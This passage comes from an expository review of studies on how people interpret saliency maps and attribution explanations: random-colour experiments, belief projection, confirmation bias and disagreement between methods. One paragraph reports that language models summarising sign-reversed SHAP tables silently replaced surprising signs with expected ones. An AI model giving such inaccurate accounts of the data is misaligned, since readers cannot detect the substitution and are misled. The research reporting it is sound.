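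Oh defends maps on similar grounds, mainly for scientists who want to learn about nature and not just about a model. Oh argues that approximate explanations can contribute to knowledge if they lead to falsifiable hypotheses that people then test. The suppressor example complicates this defence because even a perfectly accurate map can suggest a false hypothesis about nature. A scientist who followed Oh's conditions would compare tray weights with parcel weights, find no relation and drop the hypothesis. The conditions work in this case, but the knowledge comes from the comparison, and the map only suggests what to compare.

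Haufe and colleagues object that Ribeiro and colleagues never define which features LIME should highlight, so whatever LIME highlights counts as important by definition. They propose that researchers first find out what information people need, then define a correct answer mathematically before designing a method. Researchers would then analyse the method in theory and test it on data with a known answer.

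One of their examples is what a rejected loan applicant would have to change to be accepted. Karimi and colleagues defined this as a search for the smallest set of interventions that leads to the desired output, given a causal model of how the applicant's circumstances affect each other. This definition made it possible to prove that an exact answer generally requires complete knowledge of the causal model, which lenders rarely have. Without a definition, a method could have kept producing advice that nobody knew enough to give.

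A precise definition can still miss what people wanted to know, and Haufe and colleagues concede that no formal proof can rule this out. They recommend that experts from different fields agree on the definitions with the people who will use the explanations. They also doubt that one kind of explanation can serve a regulator looking for discrimination, a doctor worried about irrelevant features and an engineer who wants to remove unused inputs. In the parcel model, for example, the engineer should keep x₂, but someone looking for signs of a heavy parcel should ignore it.

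## Coloured words with random scores

When people misread a map in the planted-shortcut experiments, the fault could lie with the map, the reader or both. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) isolated the reader's part by colouring the words of short texts at random and asking people how important particular words had been to a model. No model had produced the colours, so a model's reasons could not explain how people read them.

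The texts were 150 sentences from English reviews, such as "Room was amazing". The researchers presented the supposed model as one that judges whether a review is positive or negative. They recruited 50 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person saw all the sentences in random order, with a shade of red behind each word, and rated how important one randomly chosen word per sentence was "to the model", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). This produced 7,500 ratings.

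Each person saw different random colours, so "amazing" was dark red for some people and almost white for others. The font was fixed-width, which made the length of each coloured box proportional to the number of letters in the word. The researchers included no practice round because they wanted to see whether people's ratings changed with experience.

### Separating colour from everything else

A given shade of red has no correct rating, since one careful person may call it a 4 and another a 5. Schuff and colleagues therefore asked whether anything besides colour helped to predict the ratings, rather than counting errors. If people took only the colour from the map, the length of a word would not affect its rating.

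Their statistical model, a generalised additive mixed model, treats each rating as the visible result of a continuous sense of importance. In simplified form:

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + aₚ + bₚ × colour + noise

Each f is a curve that the computer fits to the ratings and flattens if the data show little evidence of a slope. Six cut-offs divide the scale into the seven possible ratings. For example, values between 3.29 and 5.15 become a 4. If a long word added 0.5 (an invented figure) to a perceived importance of 4.8, the rating would rise from 4 to 5.

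The terms aₚ and bₚ allow for differences between raters, since person p may give high ratings in general (aₚ) or react unusually strongly to colour (bₚ). Each person gave 150 ratings, so without these terms the habits of a few people could look like a general effect. The fitted model needed almost a separate baseline and a separate response to colour for each of the 50 people, so readers interpreted the same red differently even before other factors influenced them.

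### What moved the ratings

Colour was by far the strongest influence among the properties of the words and sentences. Its effect rose across almost the whole range from the palest red to the darkest, and its test statistic was about 729, compared with at most 4.4 for any other property. People's readings of the map mostly followed the colours, and other influences only shifted those readings.

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the coloured box, since the box around a longer word shows more red than one of the same shade around a shorter word. They leave the fall largely unexplained. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, perhaps because people who see many shades at once are less sure which red is the darkest possible.

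Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences and had not levelled off by the end. The researchers suspect that people begin cautiously, to leave room for more extreme cases. If so, someone who inspects ten maps before approving a model will read them differently from someone who has already seen a hundred.

Participants also rated a word of the same shade lower when more of the other words in its sentence were darker. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because the other words in its sentence were a deeper red. This may be a reasonable way to read the map, since Jacovi and Goldberg also read heat maps as comparisons within one input. But it makes comparisons between maps unreliable, because the same score can get different ratings in different sentences.

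### The reader's own opinion

Readers rated words with strongly positive or negative meanings as more important than more neutral words of the same colour. Because the colours were random, "horrible" was no redder on average than "the", so the difference in ratings must have come from the readers. They were asked what mattered to the model, but they seem to have partly answered the easier question of what would matter to them if they judged the review themselves. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. Other researchers have proposed a formal theory of belief projection, a closely related idea.

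Some participants described doing this. One gave the red full stop after "Room was amazing" a 3 and was "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important". A neural network can rely on punctuation, and a reader like this would discount a faithful map that showed it. Another participant did the opposite, giving "best" a 2 because it was so pale, despite reasoning that it should be important as the only word in its text.

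The statistical evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other four. Its p-value was 0.0065, and a strict correction for testing ten factors would require a value below 0.005, which the others easily meet. Someone who doubts the map may also reasonably draw on their own opinion of what sentiment classifiers usually respond to, and with a real classifier this might improve their answer. But part of their rating was then settled before the map appeared, so if they say the map confirmed the model's reliance on "amazing", they are counting their own expectation as evidence.

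### Other texts and real scores

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. Colour, word length, sentence length and place in the sequence again affected ratings, although the gradual rise in ratings stopped about halfway through. Rank no longer had an effect. Capital letters, a word's position in the sentence and its grammatical role now did. The researchers did not test sentiment.

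Numerals scored 1.39 higher on the underlying scale than equally red punctuation marks, and time expressions such as "today" scored 1.70 higher. One rating step was about 1.7 wide on average, so the first difference is most of a step and the second is a whole step, though both have wide margins of error. The researchers suggest that such words matter more for deciding whether a sentence is true. If so, the German readers were also partly reporting what they would have checked themselves.

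A third study used real scores, computed with integrated gradients for a sentiment classifier. Sixty new participants gave 9,000 ratings, a third of them for ordinary coloured text and the rest for two alternative displays. With ordinary colours, word length and rank again affected the ratings, and word frequency did so for the first time. Sentence length and place in the sequence had no significant effect, and the effect of sentiment was not quite significant (p = 0.063). Each person saw only 50 sentences with ordinary colours, so the study could easily have missed small effects.

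Real scores also introduce distortions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested attribution methods on artificial texts and found that different methods tend to give their highest score to different words and sentence positions. If a real map keeps highlighting full stops, for instance, the cause may be the model or the attribution method, and the reader's own habits add to the distortion.

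### Neighbouring words

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked whether the colour of one word changes how important its neighbour seems, as with "New" and "York". They showed Wikipedia sentences to laypeople and again described the model as a fact-checker. They analysed answers from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours based on SHAP scores. For each rated word, they recorded how much darker or paler its left and right neighbours were. They also noted whether the word and either neighbour formed a set phrase, such as "ice hockey", whose words belong together grammatically and occur together unusually often.

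When the colours were random, a word of medium shade seemed more important if the word to its left was darker and the two formed a phrase. For example, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important, much as a grey square looks lighter next to a black one. However, Jacovi and colleagues prefer an explanation based on whether people attend to the whole phrase or to its details.

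The pattern was different with SHAP scores. Only right neighbours within a phrase had a significant effect, and its direction depended on how dark the rated word was. The researchers suggest this is because SHAP scores for nearby words depend on each other. It is fairly safe to conclude that neighbouring colours can affect how people read a word, but two experiments with different patterns don't provide a rule for predicting the direction of the effect.

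The experiments were also a replication, though not an independent one, since the same five researchers wrote both papers. The table shows which influences were statistically significant in each of the five experiments.

| Influence | English reviews, random (50 people) | German, random (25) | English reviews, integrated gradients (60) | Wikipedia, random (64) | Wikipedia, SHAP (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
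| Colour | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Place in the sequence | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no | not tested | not tested |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
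| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | unclear |

Jacovi and colleagues say that both of their experiments reproduced the effect of capital letters, but their own results give a p-value of 0.71 for it with SHAP scores. They make the same claim for grammatical role, but the SHAP figures they print for it seem to belong to the row for differences between raters. Only colour and word length had an effect in all five experiments.

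### Bars and corrected colours

If longer words seem more important because their coloured boxes are larger, removing the boxes should remove the effect. Schuff and colleagues tested this in the study with integrated gradients by showing each word's score as a vertical bar in a separate area, on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The curve relating word length to perceived importance became flat, as their explanation predicted.

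The bars did not help with much else. The researchers had expected the fixed top and bottom to stop people from comparing words within a sentence, but rank and word frequency still had clear effects. Ratings now also depended slightly on a word's position in the sentence, which had not mattered with ordinary colours. The bars lowered ratings by 0.60 on the underlying scale, or more than a third of a step.

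Their other remedy keeps the colours but adjusts them. The statistical model from the first study predicts how important a word will seem, given its colour, length, sentiment and so on. It also predicts how important the same colour would seem on a fixed reference word. The difference is the estimated bias:

b = p(this word) − p(reference word)

If b is positive, readers will probably overrate the word, so the program makes its colour slightly paler. If b is negative, the program makes the colour darker. Changing one word's colour also changes the rank of the others, so the program goes through the sentence repeatedly, making smaller and smaller changes. In one text that thanks a company, it made "thanks" paler and the other words darker.

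Schuff and colleagues report that correcting the colours removed the drift in ratings over the course of the study. The curve was flat with corrected colours, but the drift with ordinary colours was not significant in that study either (p = 0.26), so there may have been little to remove. With corrected colours, word length still affected ratings, though in a different pattern, and sentence length and sentiment had clearly significant effects.

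Corrected colours also raised ratings by 1.11, or about 0.7 of a step. The reference word may be one reason. The researchers chose it from random combinations of properties because its predicted rating was in the middle. It was an imaginary word of 24.6 characters, longer than any word they had used to fit the model, and its predicted rating may not be typical of real words.

A more basic drawback is that the correction makes a word paler partly because readers expect it to matter, so the colours no longer show the attribution scores alone. Anyone checking a corrected map against the classifier, for example by deleting its reddest words, would first have to recover the original scores.

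### Experts and language models as readers

The raters in all these experiments were laypeople, and no decision depended on their answers. They had little reason to study a map closely, and no later outcome could show that a rating was wrong. A doctor or an engineer might read the colours more carefully, or might have stronger opinions and rely on those instead.

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, did study experts, but they measured whether the experts found the highlighting helpful, not whether they misread it. Five medical specialists each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, with help from a classifier and a display of its attention weights. They gave the highlighting low ratings in general and bars the lowest. For systematic reviews, bars averaged 1.75 and background colour 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. Bars also caused the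 most frustration. The sample was small, and these bars ran horizontally under the words, unlike the upright ones with a fixed top. Still, a display that reduces misreading will be of little use if experts dislike it enough to switch it off.

Another way to avoid colour is to describe the scores in words. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) compared such descriptions with heat maps and concluded that people find the descriptions easier to understand. However, their template-based descriptions fell short on helpfulness and on letting people predict the model's output.

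A language model can write more fluent descriptions, but it may make the same substitution as Schuff and colleagues' participants. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave four language models tables of SHAP scores and asked for a short account of each prediction. They reversed the signs in some tables, so that scoring goals, for example, seemed to lower a football team's chance of an award. Depending on the model, between 15% and 31% of the signs in the accounts matched the original table instead of the altered one, compared with about 4% expected from the models' ordinary error rate.

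The instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked why each feature had its effect, and it is hard to explain why goals would hurt a team. The models also dated from 2024, and newer ones may follow such tables more closely. But a reader of one of these accounts cannot tell that the language model has replaced a surprising score with an expected one.

Some researchers would like language models to replace human participants. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven language models to repeat a study of counterfactual and causal explanations, and reproduced most of its conclusions. This would work less well for coloured text, because a language model that receives the scores as numbers or sentences sees no red boxes. It could show the influence of prior opinions but not of box size.

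Language models can still help test whether word scores contain enough information to be useful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had one language model predict how three others would answer a question about a passage, after seeing each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. They then repeated the predictions, adding a sentence that named the word an attribution method had scored highest for the first answer. The share of predictions that exactly matched the real answers changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points. When they instead quoted the highest-scored sentence of the passage, the share rose by 9.9 to 16.9 points.

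Here, unlike in the rating studies, each reading led to a prediction that could turn out wrong. The result supports Jacovi and colleagues' doubts about showing importance word by word. But the quoted sentence may have helped partly by drawing attention to useful text, which would improve predictions without revealing much about the model. Hong and Roth found something similar with the models' own step-by-step reasoning. One model's reasoning raised matches by 24.0 points for its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the answers of the other two models.

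## Readers who project their own reasons onto a classifier

Schuff and colleagues' participants let their own opinion of a word affect how important they thought it was to a model. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose a formula for this kind of tendency, which predicts what people will conclude from a particular saliency map. They assume belief projection, meaning that people expect a classifier to decide as they would until they learn otherwise, much as they would with a stranger. In their theory, people compare a map with the ones they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and lean towards the answer whose map it resembles more.

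### Comparing a map with one's own

Suppose a classifier has labelled a photograph either "toaster" or "quill", and a reader who doesn't know which sees a saliency map for the decision. Yang and colleagues describe the change in the reader's belief with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining a belief with new evidence:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ (p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x))

In this formula, x is the photograph, c is a label and e is the saliency map. The prior, P(c | x), is how strongly the reader believes, before seeing the map, that the classifier chose c. The posterior, P(c | e, x), is how strongly the reader believes it afterwards. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), measures how well the map fits label c. The sum runs over every label c′ under consideration, including c, so the posteriors add up to one.

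A reader who knew how the classifier worked could use the probability of getting this map if the classifier had chosen c. Most readers don't know that, so Yang and colleagues assume that they ask how likely they would have been to produce the map themselves:

p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − sim(e, d)))

Here d is the map the reader would have drawn for label c, sim(e, d) is its similarity to the real map on a scale from 0 to 1, and exp is the exponential function. The positive number λ controls how quickly the fit gets worse as the maps become less alike. The shape of the curve comes from a law Shepard proposed in 1987, which says that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

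To measure similarity, the researchers use cosine similarity:

sim(e, d) = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√(Σ eᵢ²) × √(Σ dᵢ²))

The scores of pixel i in the two maps are eᵢ and dᵢ. The numerator is large when the same pixels are bright in both maps, and the denominator removes the effect of overall brightness. If a photograph had only four pixels and the real map scored them 1, 1, 0 and 0, a drawing with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would have a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71. A drawing with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 0 would have a similarity of 0.

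Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reader gives "toaster" a prior of 0.7 and "quill" 0.3, and that λ is 3. The map has a similarity of 0.2 to the reader's toaster drawing and 0.8 to the quill drawing. The leading factor λ is the same for both labels and cancels, leaving exp(−2.4) = 0.091 for toaster and exp(−0.6) = 0.549 for quill. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.064 and 0.165, so belief in quill rises from 0.3 to 0.165 / 0.229, or about 0.72. If the similarities are swapped, belief in toaster rises from 0.7 to about 0.93.

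So a reader who applies the same rule to each map can end up correcting an expectation or confirming it, but correcting it takes stronger evidence. In this example, the map must resemble the quill drawing more than the toaster drawing by about 0.28 before the reader considers the two labels equally likely.

The formula also implies that some faithful maps will leave the reader's belief unchanged. If the classifier chose "quill" because of a watermark in the corner, and the map correctly highlights the watermark, the map will look equally unlike both drawings. The two likelihoods are then the same, so the reader still favours toaster by 0.7 to 0.3. A real reader might notice the watermark and wonder about it, as many of Ribeiro and colleagues' students did with the snow, but the formula doesn't account for this.

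### Eighty-nine photographs

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 30 of which the ResNet-50 network had classified correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, people chose which of two labels they thought the network had given. These were the true label and either the network's wrong answer or, if the network was right, the class it was most likely to confuse with the true one. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and another 46 also saw saliency maps. The researchers made these maps by covering each photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaging the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network more confident in its answer.

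Without maps, people expected the network to give the true label in 73% of trials, but it had done so for only 34% of the photographs. The table shows how often people's predictions matched the network's answer, calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients.

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% |
| Network right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% |

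The maps helped people when the network was wrong but not when it was right. They therefore corrected expectations more than they confirmed them, at least on these photographs, where most expectations were wrong. Even with maps, people did slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting the network's errors. On 33 of the 89 photographs, predictions were less accurate with the map than without it. Some of these drops may be due to chance, which can shift the result for one photograph by about 10 percentage points in groups this small.

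The 73% figure fits belief projection, but it would also fit people who just think image classifiers are accurate. Both explanations lead to the same prediction when a photograph is easy. The comparison with drawings is a more specific test, because people can't work out what a map for "quill" should look like just from trusting the classifier.

For this comparison, 65 other participants marked the regions of the same photographs that were important for the true label, and 72 marked those important for the alternative. The researchers put the average drawings into the formula, with the no-map group's answers as the prior, to predict the answers of the people who saw maps. Across the 89 photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86.

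That correlation makes the theory look better than it is, because the no-map group's answers already matched the network's far more often on some photographs than on others. A prediction that ignored the maps would probably have correlated strongly too. A better test is how much the formula improves on such a prediction. On average, the maps changed people's accuracy by 8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 17, so a prediction that ignored them would typically have been off by about 19 points. By the researchers' error figures, the full formula reduces this to about 15. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.006), and it is not just the result of fitting the data, because the researchers chose λ for each photograph without using that photograph's data.

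Yang and colleagues' formula also outperformed two altered versions. One replaced cosine similarity with the sum of the differences between pixels, and did slightly worse (p = 0.02). The other replaced the exponential with a symmetrical curve, under which a map might be most convincing when it is only half similar to the drawing. The second version was a weak competitor, because few people would expect readers to behave that way, and for one setting of its parameter the curve is flat and the map has no effect.

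The drawings raise another doubt. For the alternative label, people were asked to mark what they believed "the robot" had attended to, but for the true label they were asked only to enclose the object. Someone who outlined a toaster wouldn't necessarily give that outline as a reason for calling it a toaster.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that gives a better idea of how strongly people project. It compares participants with three imaginary predictors. One guesses at random, one knows the classifier perfectly, and one knows every true label and assumes that the classifier does too. The last represents full projection, and would predict all of the classifier's correct answers and none of its errors. The 76 people who saw no explanations predicted 85% of the correct answers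 and 33% of the errors. This is only slightly closer to full projection than to guessing, although the researchers consider full projection the closest match. If each pair of percentages is plotted as a point on a graph, the participants are 36 points from full projection and 39 from guessing. Some of the categories, such as two breeds of terrier, were hard to tell apart, and people who don't know the difference have little knowledge to project onto the classifier.

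Another 66 people saw saliency maps along with example photographs of both categories. They predicted 79% of the classifier's correct answers and 44% of its errors, much the same pattern as in the later study. According to Yang, Vong and colleagues, maps are most useful for spotting errors in familiar categories. For example, most people know what a barn looks like and expect a map of one to highlight the building, so a map that highlights the weathervane more may lead them to suspect that the classifier mistook the barn for a flagpole.

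### One average reader

The theory describes a person who makes a drawing and compares a saliency map with it, but no participant in the 2022 experiment did both. One group supplied the priors, two others supplied the drawings, and a fourth supplied the answers. The researchers then averaged the responses within each group.

The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who had drawn maps for the true label, because their drawings strayed too far from the average. A pilot study had suggested that such people weren't paying attention, and many of them probably weren't. But the rule would also remove an attentive person who thought the slots alone were enough to identify a toaster. The stricter limit they had preregistered would have removed 82% of the 160. The results were about the same under either limit, but this doesn't show whether they would hold if the people removed by both limits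 were included.

Averages can hide large differences between readers. In the toaster example, a prior of 0.7 could describe 100 people who each give toaster a 70% chance. It could also describe 70 people who are 99% sure of toaster and 30 who are 99% sure of quill. If everyone sees the map that looks more like the quill drawing, average belief in quill rises from 0.30 to 0.72 in the first group, but only to 0.34 in the second, because its members were already nearly certain. A formula that uses only the average prior would give 0.72 for both groups.

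The 2021 results suggest that readers differ in how they use explanations. The margins of error were more than twice as wide for people who saw explanations as for those who didn't, although the groups were similar in size. If these margins mainly reflect differences between people, the explanations made participants less alike. This would fit Schuff and colleagues' finding that readers of coloured text needed almost individual baselines. The theory may therefore predict a group's answers reasonably well but still be wrong about many of its members.

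In a direct test, each person would draw a map, then see the real one and make a prediction. If the theory is right, people whose drawings are closer to the real map should change their minds in a predictable direction, and their own drawings should predict this better than other people's do. Drawing first might also help readers. *Mitigating Confirmation Bias through Hand-Drawing Videos* (2026) cites research on data charts in which people reached better conclusions if they sketched their expectations before seeing the data, because they could compare the two directly.

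### Judging the map by one's expectations

Readers who accept a saliency map as correct can compare it with their own reasons to work out what the classifier answered. People can also use this comparison to judge the map itself. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) call this habit "explanation confirmation bias" and admit to it themselves. When they reviewed their machine-made maps before the study, they thought highly of those that highlighted the words they would have chosen and were disappointed and frustrated by the others.

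Explanation confirmation bias is a more serious problem for testing a model, because a reader who has it will conclude that a surprising map is bad and keep their expectation. A reader who follows Yang and colleagues' formula can at least learn from such a map that the classifier gave an unexpected answer.

Pafla and colleagues studied a task in which the language model BERT answers questions about short passages. They asked 40 people to answer such questions and explain their answers, either in writing or by highlighting words in the passage. They then computed saliency maps for BERT's answers with integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. On the words that people had highlighted, the machine maps overlapped with the human ones by only 22% to 24% when BERT and the person were both right or both wrong. To make the machine maps look more human, the researchers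 showed only the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as a person typically highlighted.

Next, 136 new participants judged whether answers were correct, with each group seeing a different kind of explanation. All of them believed that the answers and explanations came from an AI system. On a five-point scale, they rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than the integrated gradients maps, which were computed from a real model. But in the group that saw human highlights, people had also supplied the answers, so there was no model for the highlights to explain. Despite the higher ratings, participants did not judge answers significantly more accurately with the human highlights than with the maps.

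Pafla and colleagues see signs of explanation confirmation bias in how participants rated the quality of the explanations. Human highlights scored higher than integrated gradients only when the answer was correct. They suggest that readers of a correct answer agree on which words should be highlighted and give lower ratings to a map that misses them. This is plausible, but a simpler possible explanation is that people liked maps that took them straight to the relevant line. Another group saw maps that highlighted only the answer in the passage and rated them about as well as the human highlights, and people finished faster with both kinds of map than with integrated gradients. The researchers didn't ask the raters which words they would have highlighted, so they couldn't check whether ratings rose as the maps matched those words more closely. Their own admission is the more direct evidence,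 and it matters because researchers decide which attribution methods to develop and publish.

Readers' prior beliefs can also affect which method performs best in a user study. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, controlled for these beliefs in two kinds of experiment by using models of varying quality and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). The controls changed their conclusions about which methods performed best.

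Another option is to use a task that nobody has an opinion about. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes a study with a fictional shape-classification task, so that participants could not fall back on their own judgement and had to think about what they really knew of the system. This is a good way to find out what a map conveys by itself, but it is less useful for predicting how experts will read one.

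A map may also fail to correct readers when it contradicts them. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) argues that an explanation that conflicts with a strong belief draws attention to the feature in question and away from everything else. If a loan officer thinks a long tenancy counts against an applicant, but the map highlights it in the applicant's favour, this argument implies that the officer may overestimate how much tenancy matters and neglect the applicant's other details.

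### Choosing between conflicting maps

Readers' expectations can influence them even more when they can choose between maps. According to a review by Nickerson, summarised in *What's the Difference?* (2026), confirmation bias also affects how people search for information. A reader with six attribution methods can look for the map that fits their expectations, instead of only interpreting a single vague one.

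Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They usually compared the five or ten features each method ranked as most important, and counted any difference in the features, their order or their signs as a disagreement. Hardly any compared the scores themselves, because different methods calculate them on different scales.

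Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of their top k features that two methods share. If they share three of their top five, their feature agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it also has the same rank in both lists. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement between most pairs of methods was below 0.1. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between the pixel scores from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, but LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored whole segments of the picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90.

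To see how people deal with such conflicts, the researchers recruited 25 participants (24 according to their introduction) for an online study, about half from universities and half from companies. The model was a network that predicted whether COMPAS, a program American judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending, would rate a defendant as high or low risk. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, presented as bar charts of seven features, such as age, race and number of earlier crimes, rather than as coloured images. According to the appendix, the researchers had picked the defendant on whom each pair of methods agreed best. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

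When participants saw a disagreement, they could rely on one explanation or answer "it depends", and they chose "it depends" in 38% of cases. They gave three main reasons for their choices. In 33% of cases they considered one method better in general, for example because its paper was newer or its theory more rigorous. In 32% they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME or SHAP suited tabular data. One participant doubted an explanation because it seemed unlikely that every feature had counted towards the same result.

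Yang and colleagues' formula shows how choosing between maps by intuition can make a reader overconfident. Suppose the reader who favours toaster by 0.7 to 0.3 gets two maps of the same decision. One has a similarity of 0.8 to the toaster drawing and 0.2 to the quill drawing, and the other has the reverse. If the reader gives both maps equal weight, they cancel out and belief in toaster stays at 0.7. If the reader trusts only the map that looks right, belief in toaster rises to 0.93, even though the two maps together favour neither answer and the classifier may well have answered "quill".

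In the COMPAS example, someone might prefer an explanation that highlights earlier crimes to one that highlights race, because earlier crimes seem a more sensible basis for a risk score. If the network relied on race, this person would have rejected the explanation that revealed it. Intuition still has some value, since a strange explanation can result from a fault in the method. But if someone chooses a map because it matches their view, it isn't independent evidence for that view.

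The study can't show whether intuition led people to the better explanation, because nobody knew what the network relied on. Researchers could check this using a network with a planted rule, like those Adebayo and colleagues trained. People may also have more opinions about bar charts of seven named features than about a blurred patch on a photograph.

Readers can resolve some of these conflicts without intuition. In the COMPAS results, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, while methods from different pairs often disagreed. This matches Ancona and colleagues' distinction between the effect of a small change in an input and that input's contribution to the output. A participant who answered "it depends" said, for nearly the same reason, that the choice depended on whether one wanted a comparison with a baseline or the model's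 immediate local behaviour.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting engineers control, while training a model, how much explanation methods disagree about it. This would spare people from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they handled disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who said they had encountered the problem, seven had personal rules, such as using their favourite method, and five had no solution. Krishna and colleagues report these 12 people as the 86% who either relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know what to do. The other two said they would measure how faithful each explanation was, although the deletion scores they might use for this often also disagree.

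## Telling a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones

Krishna and colleagues' participants had no way to find out which of two conflicting explanations was better. But when a photograph has a known label, researchers can easily check whether a classifier's answer was right. They can show people the answer and a saliency map, ask them whether the answer is right, and count their mistakes. They can also hide the classifier's answer and ask people to predict it, as Colin and colleagues did with huskies and wolves. Hong and Roth credit earlier researchers, including Hase and Bansal in 2020, with distinguishing two versions of this prediction task. In forward simulation, people predict a model's output from the input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed input.

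People can do well at these tasks without a map, so the best test is to compare how well people do with maps against how well others do without them, as in Iyer and colleagues' study of agents.

### One answer at a time

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four explanation methods, Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, in 19 online studies with 50 people each. BagNet is a network that scores small regions of a photograph separately and adds up the scores, so its heat map shows the numbers that decide its answer. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are networks that compare parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, while ProtoTree uses them in a decision tree.

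In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and said how confident they were in the prediction. Most of the studies used photographs of 200 bird species, which few people can tell apart. The researchers also left out the class names so nobody could check the label against the photograph. The table shows how often participants thought the prediction was right.

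| Method and photographs | When it was right | When it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 points |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 points |

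Kim and colleagues emphasise that participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, but the differences in the last column are better evidence of whether the explanations were useful. Signal detection theory, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies to explanations of recommendations, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The hit rate is the share of right predictions that people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong ones they accept. Someone who accepts every prediction scores 100% on both rates and so hasn't distinguished right predictions from wrong ones.

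By this standard, the explanations helped little with ProtoTree or with BagNet on ImageNet, where differences of 3.2 and 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. BagNet and ProtoPNet did better on birds. But the method hardly affected how often people said yes. Averaged over right and wrong predictions, the rate was between 63% and 70% in all six cases, although the explanations looked very different.

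### Confirmation bias or a habit of saying yes

Kim and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, meaning that people who get an explanation tend to believe the prediction even if it is wrong. But confirmation bias requires an existing belief. The participants couldn't identify the birds and didn't know which species the model had named, so they had no prior opinion for a map to confirm.

They may have believed that the model was usually right because they trusted machines in general, and they might have trusted it just as much without an explanation. That trust could even be reasonable. Someone who assumes that a classifier is right two times out of three, but can't tell which times, may well accept about two thirds of its right answers and two thirds of its wrong ones. Some people also tend to agree with any suggestion in a questionnaire. Any of these habits could produce the numbers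 in the table.

A group without explanations would help separate these possibilities. Kim and colleagues left it out because, without class names, its members would have had no relevant information, but that would make the group a useful baseline here. If people who see only a photograph and an unnamed prediction also say yes about 65% of the time, the explanations didn't cause the high acceptance. If they say yes 50% of the time, the explanations probably did. Another group could see heat maps made from other photographs, to check whether any coloured picture has the same effect.

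To separate trust from a habit of saying yes, researchers could ask half the participants whether the prediction is *wrong*. People who trust the model would then say no, and people who agree with everything would still say yes. To test for confirmation bias, researchers would need to change what participants believe beforehand. They could tell one group that the classifier usually gets such birds right and another that it usually gets them wrong, then show both groups the same maps. If the maps pushed each group further towards what it already believed, that would be good evidence of the bias.

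The explanations may still have increased acceptance. Müller cites several other studies in which saliency maps made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. But HIVE can't show that this happened to its own participants, or why.

### Four maps for one photograph

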